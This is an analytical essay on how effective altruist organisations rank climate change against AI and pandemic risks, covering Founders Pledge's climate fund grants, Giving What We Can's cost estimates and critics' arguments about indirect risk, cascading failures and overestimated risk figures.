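Founders Pledge directs its climate money at the scenarios that Halstead considers least likely. Its *Help humanity be prepared for when shit hits the fan* explains that climate change becomes harder to manage as it gets more extreme, so a small chance of 6°C may deserve more attention than its probability suggests. The climate team, crediting MacAskill and Halstead with the argument, reasons that if the world is heading for 6°C, climate diplomacy has probably collapsed, and wind, solar and green hydrogen have fallen short of expectations. Emerging economies have probably also grown rich by burning fossil fuels, and AI may have caused explosive growth that was not low-carbon.

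Founders Pledge sees little room for donors to prevent these failures, because governments and other donors already support diplomacy and renewables, and holding back growth in poor countries would be morally objectionable. It looks instead for projects that would help most if the failures happened, such as advanced nuclear power, geothermal energy from very hot rock deep underground, and cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

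Whether donors should focus on extreme warming depends on which harms they count. Bressler estimates 83 million heat deaths at about 4°C. If the chance of that much warming is 5%, this comes to roughly 4 million expected deaths, less than half of his figure for 2.4°C. On these figures, most of the expected deaths come from less extreme warming. The case for focusing on the extremes is stronger if donors are worried about tipping points, wars or the collapse of civilisation, which become much more likely at high temperatures. Cheap clean energy would help in either case, so the strategy doesn't depend entirely on which harms donors count.

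Founders Pledge doesn't give a probability that climate change will end civilisation. It also funds work on other extreme risks, such as AI, engineered pandemics and great power war. Its 2018 report on existential risks covered pandemics prominently before COVID-19.

### How the fund responded to US policy in 2025

In 2025 the US government turned against much of its own climate policy, so one of the failures on the team's list had partly happened. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes how the team responded. In January the team published *All In*, a donor guide that recommended protecting the Department of Energy's capacity to fund clean energy and making it easier to get permits for new projects. The guide assumed that government agencies would remain intact and that Congress would control spending. When the new administration cut staff and withheld money Congress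 had already approved, the team held back some larger grants and switched to defending existing institutions.

The fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, more than half of everything it had ever given. Its largest grants included:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY/US | $22.8 million | Building up right-of-centre climate groups |
| Quantified Carbon | $5 million | Repowering coal plants in Asia |
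| Innovation Initiative | $3.5 million | Continuing energy policy work after a major funder, Breakthrough Energy, closed its programme |
| Energy Futures Initiative | $2 million | Documenting staff and funding cuts at the Department of Energy |
| EU Climate Innovation Hub | $1.2 million | Coordinating European advocates of clean technology |
| DEPLOY/US | $1 million | Defending the Loan Programs Office, which finances new energy technology |

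Founders Pledge still chose neglected work when it funded the defence of policy, although defending policy looks like a departure from its earlier strategy. Right-of-centre climate groups in the US had been receiving about $30 million a year in total, less than a tenth of what some individual left-of-centre groups received. While most climate donors defended tax credits for mature technologies, the fund gave money to eight conservative groups to defend the Loan Programs Office. Congress kept the office in its July 2025 budget law. Founders Pledge counts this as a success for the grant, but the Energy Secretary also praised the office, so Congress might have kept it without the grant.

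In November 2025 the team published *Robust to Risk*, which recommends "robust diversification", or spreading grants across regions and approaches that are unlikely to fail at the same time. More than three quarters of the fund's 2025 grants still went to work in the US, although Founders Pledge says emerging economies will produce the vast majority of future emissions. For 2026 the fund planned to grant at least another $40 million and to do more in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea.

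### Giving What We Can's cause report

Giving What We Can worked on global health before it turned to climate change, and its researchers measured the problem mainly in illness and poverty. *Climate Change Cause Area Report* (Hillebrandt, Snowden and colleagues, about 2016) rated climate change 5 out of 5 for impact, 1 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability. It gave no probability of extinction, but cited a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, diarrhoea, malaria and childhood undernutrition.

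Giving What We Can's method would have captured very little of the risk of extinction. It estimated that emitting 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide leads to the loss of one year of healthy life, counting harm over 200 years and discounting it by 3% a year. At that rate, harm a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same harm today. Halstead rejects discounting people's welfare just because they live later. A high impact score from Giving What We Can is compatible with his tiny estimates of extinction risk, because the score is based on discounted losses of healthy life rather than the probability of extinction.

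For donors who wanted to cut emissions, Hillebrandt and colleagues recommended Cool Earth, which helps rainforest communities earn enough that they don't need to sell their land to loggers. They estimated that it prevented a tonne of emissions for $1.34, compared with about $10 for a typical carbon offset. If preventing 5,000 tonnes saves one year of healthy life, each year saved costs $6,700. The cost fell to $760 if they also counted the surrounding forest that Cool Earth said it protected, but they couldn't verify this claim. They expected private donations to do the most good in global health, where cheap treatments can prevent many of the deaths that climate change would otherwise cause.

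Hillebrandt and colleagues were much more cautious about advocacy than Founders Pledge is. Sandbag, which campaigns on the EU's carbon market, had lobbied for the removal of permits equivalent to 225 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on a budget of $315,000. If Sandbag deserved all the credit, it prevented a tonne for $0.0014, almost a thousand times more cheaply than Cool Earth. They didn't recommend it because they couldn't tell how much its lobbying had contributed. But even with only 1% of the credit, its cost would be $0.14 a tonne, about a tenth of Cool Earth's. Their preference for measurable results may have led them to recommend a much less effective charity, although Sandbag's past success doesn't show what further donations would have achieved.

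### Why recommend climate charities at all?

An organisation can recommend climate charities and still think other problems are more pressing, because some donors have already decided to give to climate change. Someone who switches from a $10 offset to Cool Earth at $1.34 prevents about seven times as many emissions without changing their mind about AI or malaria. Donors can also influence the large sums that governments spend. Johannes Ackva, who manages the Founders Pledge climate fund, points out in the *Climate Fund Impact Report* that philanthropy makes up only about 1/200th of climate spending. A small grant that improves how governments spend the rest could do far more than its size suggests, even in a field that isn't neglected overall.

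Halstead helped create the fund and would like governments to spend more on climate change, but he thinks a donor who is open to any cause can do more good elsewhere. A good climate fund risks attracting some of these donors too. It would do more harm than good if more than a tenth of its money would otherwise have gone to a cause that does ten times as much good per dollar, and the rest would not have been donated at all.

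## Criticism of the ranking, and the replies

Critics of the ranking object to how effective altruists treat the indirect risk, the gaps in climate research, the suffering that climate change causes short of extinction, and the weaker evidence behind risk estimates for AI and pandemics. Few of these critics think that heat, floods and failed harvests will kill everyone.

### The indirect risk

In May 2022, 80,000 Hours posted part of Hilton's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought it odd that the extract covered only extinction caused directly by climate change, which almost no serious researcher considers likely. Johannes Ackva of Founders Pledge agreed. He thought most of the long-term danger was plausibly indirect, and he correctly argued that 80,000 Hours had no grounds for capping the indirect risk at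 ten times the direct risk.

Ackva also questioned the preference for tackling threats directly. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours had compared humanity to a company with several failing sources of revenue. If each were failing for a different reason, the managers might do best to fix the company's culture. But there seem to be only a few ways for humanity to go extinct, so 80,000 Hours thinks it makes more sense to work on each one. Ackva replied that direct work might not succeed. In an extreme case, the safety of AI could depend entirely on geopolitics in 2035, and technical research would achieve nothing. Even then, someone could work on relations between the US and China, which is much more direct than cutting emissions. Ackva said he had never recommended climate work as a way to prevent pandemics.

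Halstead replied that other threats have indirect effects too, and probably larger ones. If many people could make biological weapons, repeated outbreaks might stop trade and travel, and governments might resort to mass surveillance. He also repeated his view that climate change is a weak driver of great power war. Belfield pointed to South Asia, where a heatwave could ruin harvests, force people to migrate and raise tensions until someone used a nuclear weapon by accident. He thought Halstead paid too much attention to average food production and too little to sudden shocks.

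David Denkenberger, who studies food catastrophes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a UK government study of extreme weather hitting harvests on several continents at once. The study estimated the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year, and at perhaps 80% over the century as the climate warms. Even without further warming, a constant 1% a year would add up to about 56% by 2100, so preparing food supplies for such a shock may be at least as valuable as cutting emissions.

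The forum post *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* adds migration and diplomacy to the list of indirect risks. It cites a projection that climate change could force 216 million people to move within their countries by 2050. A reader answered that Americans moving between states at the 2019 rate would make about as many moves over the same period. This comparison isn't very reassuring, because people who choose to move usually have somewhere to go. The post also warns that poor countries angry about climate damage may refuse to cooperate on biological weapons. Another reader objected that almost any serious problem makes cooperation harder.

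Including the indirect risk mainly changes how climate change compares with nuclear war. Ord's highest guess for how much climate change adds to existential risk indirectly is 1 percentage point. Adding his direct estimate gives 1.1%, which is eleven times his figure for nuclear war, a third of his figure for engineered pandemics and a ninth of his figure for AI. But pandemics get about a tenth as much money as climate change, and AI alignment and control about a hundredth. If doubling the spending on each problem solved the same share of it, an extra dollar would still do about 30 times as much good on pandemics as on climate change, and 900 times as much on AI. So Belfield and Ackva's criticism could move climate change above nuclear war, but is unlikely to move it to the top of the ranking.

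### Cascading failures

Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, thinks effective altruists are wrong to treat threats as a list of separate hazards. He criticised Halstead's report for leaving out cascading risks, in which one failure sets off others. When Halstead asked for an example, Futerman described a world that depends on expensive flood defences and new farming methods. A drought and an economic crisis make these too costly to maintain, an engineered pandemic kills 1% of the world's population, and India's government collapses. China then cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra river, and someone sets off a tactical nuclear weapon. Futerman said this was only one of thousands of possible sequences.

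Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, gives a more convincing example. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and NATO sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A nuclear war stops the spraying, so the survivors of a nuclear winter face 4.5°C of warming within decades. An altered smallpox virus has also escaped from a laboratory, and the easily mined fossil fuels that people would need to rebuild are gone. Besides helping to start the war, climate change makes it much harder to survive, an interaction that Halstead's models leave out.

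Still, both stories depend on nuclear weapons and an engineered or altered virus. Preventing either would stop the cascade, which supports 80,000 Hours' preference for working on those threats directly. Kemp would rather tackle the common causes of many threats, such as inequality and the political power of fossil fuel companies. That might prevent more cascades, but he doesn't show that one more person or dollar could make much difference to such large problems.

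Halstead also argued that Futerman's reasoning proves too much. If cascades from climate change add between 0.01 and 1 percentage points of existential risk, he said, then badly priced water, antibiotic resistance and the drug war should add similar amounts, and humanity would almost certainly be doomed. But the eleven such problems he listed would add about 0.1 points in total at the bottom of his range and 11 at the top, so they don't support that conclusion. Hilton's indirect estimate is at the bottom of that range, where the argument leads to no absurd conclusion. Halstead is right, though, that climate change isn't unusual in having indirect effects.

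The two sides also disagreed about history. Kemp noted that droughts and small changes in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of states. The Mayan city of Caracol survived one drought with little damage but broke down during a similar one, when war and inequality had already divided it. Halstead replied that most such collapses were local and followed cooling, in societies where more than 90% of people farmed. Deaths from weather disasters have since fallen dramatically. Futerman answered that today's global economy is too new to have been tested. If a cascade of failures had a 5% chance of occurring each century, there would still be about a 97% chance of fifty years without one. The recent record therefore can't rule out a risk that large, although most cascades would stop well short of extinction.

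### What the IPCC leaves out

80,000 Hours relies heavily on the IPCC, whose latest assessment contains nothing to suggest that climate change will destroy civilisation. "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Kemp and others, argued that researchers have barely studied the question. In his 2023 chapter, Kemp reports that fewer than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC assessments are 3°C or higher. Yet in a *Nature* survey, more than 60% of IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100.

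Matthew Burgess and colleagues published a critical comment on "Climate Endgame". Kemp's team replied that extreme climate change involves much more than the highest standard emissions scenario. Halstead also disputed the claim that research neglects high levels of warming. Many studies name an emissions scenario rather than a temperature, so a search for temperatures misses them. The most heavily studied scenario leads to about 4–5°C of warming by 2100.

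Both sides can be right, because researchers have often studied what 4–5°C of warming would do to crops, coastlines and workers, but have rarely asked whether the combined damage could bring down governments or cause mass death. Kemp names only one review that attempts this. He also says that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown, or any other suspected cause, could lead to human extinction.

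Halstead's best evidence against collapse comes from economic models. One model he trusts adds up many kinds of damage from around 5°C of warming and finds a loss equivalent to about 5% of GDP in 2100, in a world much richer than today's. But the model leaves out wars and mass migration, so it can't show that they are unlikely. The University of Exeter's *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026) warns that the models used by governments and investors increasingly understate the risks as the world approaches 2°C. This weakens Halstead's evidence, although economic losses may be much larger than the models estimate and still fall short of an existential catastrophe.

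Kemp also makes mistakes. He puts the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes 4.5°C or more of warming at 18%, but the IPCC's likely range of 2.5–4°C, which he also quotes, implies only about a 17% chance of exceeding even 4°C. He is more persuasive when he argues that Ord and MacAskill answered easier questions than the ones they had asked. Ord considered whether the whole Earth would become uninhabitable, and MacAskill whether large-scale farming would become impossible, but civilisation could collapse long before either happened.

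A related dispute was about "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought of. Hilton wrote that civilisation looked safe even after trying to account for them. A forum reader asked how anyone could do that. Hilton replied that physics, temperature records and evidence from the distant past all limit how much warming an undiscovered feedback could cause, and he cited the IPCC passage that combines this evidence.

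The reader checked the passage and found that it applies only to climate sensitivity. The IPCC had decided that its estimate of warming needed no extra allowance for deep uncertainty, but it had not said the same about how societies would respond. The reader was right, and Hilton's claim about civilisation was too strong. The IPCC can also only summarise existing research, so its silence about collapse is weak evidence when hardly anyone has studied it.

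Hilton's case that people would survive rests mainly on how much land would remain habitable, so it depends less on that passage. But a very low estimate should allow for mistakes in the argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he has overlooked something important, and that the extinction risk would then be 1 in 1,000. That would add 1 in 100,000 to the risk, ten times his upper limit for the direct risk. It would still be a thousandth of his 1% estimate for AI.

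### Suffering short of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the emphasis on extinction. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres accepted that runaway warming was unlikely but listed the disasters to expect even without it, from famines and megadroughts to mass migration and war. In *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Torres accused 80,000 Hours, Halstead and others of painting a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis.

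That accusation is unfair. A reader of the article checked the sources Torres cited and found that 80,000 Hours expects climate change to push millions into poverty and destroy ecosystems. Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world. 80,000 Hours wants society to do far more about it, and ranks problems only by where one more person would help most.

Torres has a better case against MacAskill. Freethought Blogs' *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) quotes Torres criticising MacAskill's "insouciant attitude about climate change". MacAskill had written that farming would probably still be possible with 15°C of warming, because the heat wouldn't exceed lethal limits for crops in most regions. The same reader who had defended 80,000 Hours pointed out that heat can ruin a harvest well before it kills the plants. According to MacAskill's own source, 30–34°C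 at flowering time can destroy almost the entire yield, though the lethal limit is about 45–47°C. If that is right, MacAskill was much too confident about food.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to two earlier essays by Torres, recommends separating disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. The distinction is useful here because Torres and 80,000 Hours agree on much of the damage that climate change will do. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give the survival of future generations relative to the suffering of people alive now.

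A forum contributor made a more sympathetic case in 2019, citing the Stern Review, a British government study which estimated that climate change could cause an extra 165,000 to 250,000 child deaths a year in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa by 2100. The 80,000 Hours podcast had hardly covered the subject, and the contributor reasonably worried that this would put off newcomers who cared about it. The contributor also wanted to add urgency to the criteria of scale, neglectedness and tractability, because delay makes climate change harder to solve. But urgency would probably favour AI more, since Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038.

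Effective altruists may also have underestimated how many lives climate work could save. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused 10.2 million deaths in 2012, about ten times the yearly heat deaths in Bressler's projection for 4.1°C of warming. Other estimates for air pollution are much lower, but even if it causes only a few million deaths a year, replacing fossil fuels would save more lives through cleaner air than by preventing heat deaths. However, filters and cleaner stoves can reduce pollution without affecting the climate, and they may save lives more cheaply.

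The reply about the margin doesn't answer the complaint about injustice. Kemp cites Oxfam research which found that the richest 1% of humanity emit more than twice as much as the poorest half. Someone who thinks large emitters owe compensation to the people they harm has a reason to pay it, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' three factors measure how much good an action does, so they can't settle whether large emitters owe compensation.

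Longtermists might also have reason to care about the lasting damage. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* argues that higher temperatures and chronic disasters could make life worse for a vast number of future people. A reader replied that the effects would last less than 1,000 years, while humanity could survive for billions. The physical effects will last longer than that. Halstead's forum summary, *Climate change and longtermism*, projects a sea level rise of 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years. But the longer-term rise averages only 10 centimetres a century, which should be far easier to adapt to than this century's rise.

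According to the same post, the best climate projects may do more good than weaker projects in a higher-ranked field. This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' ranking, which compares whole problems. The ranking alone is therefore not a reason for a donor to turn down an unusually good climate opportunity.

### Unequal standards of evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad, a former researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks in general. His blog series, which he outlines in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, begins with climate change and moves on to AI and pandemics. He draws on Halstead's report to argue that even Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is too high. He also thinks effective altruists give their highest estimates to the threats that are hardest to check. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast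 episode *David Thorstad* (2025), he described the turn to longtermism as a move away from work backed by strong evidence.

Futerman noticed the same inconsistency but drew the opposite conclusion. He asked why Halstead accepted speculative forecasts for AI and pandemics while demanding a detailed causal story for climate change. Halstead answered that such a story is harder to tell for climate change. He said that anyone who reads about the falling cost of making DNA can see within half an hour how it could lead to a global catastrophe, whereas he had studied climate change for six years and still couldn't see how it could cause one. This is a good reason to worry more about pandemics, but a clear mechanism doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and the ranking depends on risks differing by a factor of ten or a hundred.

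The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, argues that ranking threats makes the problem of overestimation worse, because the threats people have overestimated tend to rise to the top. In titotal's simulation, a researcher estimates 100 threats and gets within a factor of 100 of the true risk about two thirds of the time. The simulation assumes that a risk ten times larger is ten times less common. The researcher typically overestimates the threat ranked first by a factor of 60,000.

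The result is so large because the biggest of 100 errors is usually about 2.5 times the typical size. If the typical error is two orders of magnitude, the biggest is about five, or a factor of 100,000, while the true risks vary much less. If the typical error were a factor of 10, the same model would produce an overestimate of roughly a hundredfold, and even correcting for that would eliminate the difference between Ord's estimates for AI and climate change. titotal warns that the inputs are very uncertain. The size of the errors can also change, and Ord thought by 2025 that the case for AI risk had become less speculative.

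80,000 Hours replies that uncertainty about the models could also mean that the risks from AI and pandemics are higher than it estimates. That is true, but an estimate of 10% can rise at most tenfold, while it can fall by a factor of a thousand or more. Thorstad and titotal therefore have a good argument for lowering the highest estimates, although neither shows by how much.

Lower estimates for AI and pandemics wouldn't necessarily move climate change up the ranking, because much of its indirect risk passes through those same threats. For example, if the true AI risk is a hundred times smaller than Hilton's estimate, the risk climate change adds through AI is a hundred times smaller too. titotal says rankings may be unfair to threats with better evidence, such as nuclear war and asteroids. Thorstad thinks that without the claims about existential risk, preventing malaria might do more good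 than preventing pandemics.
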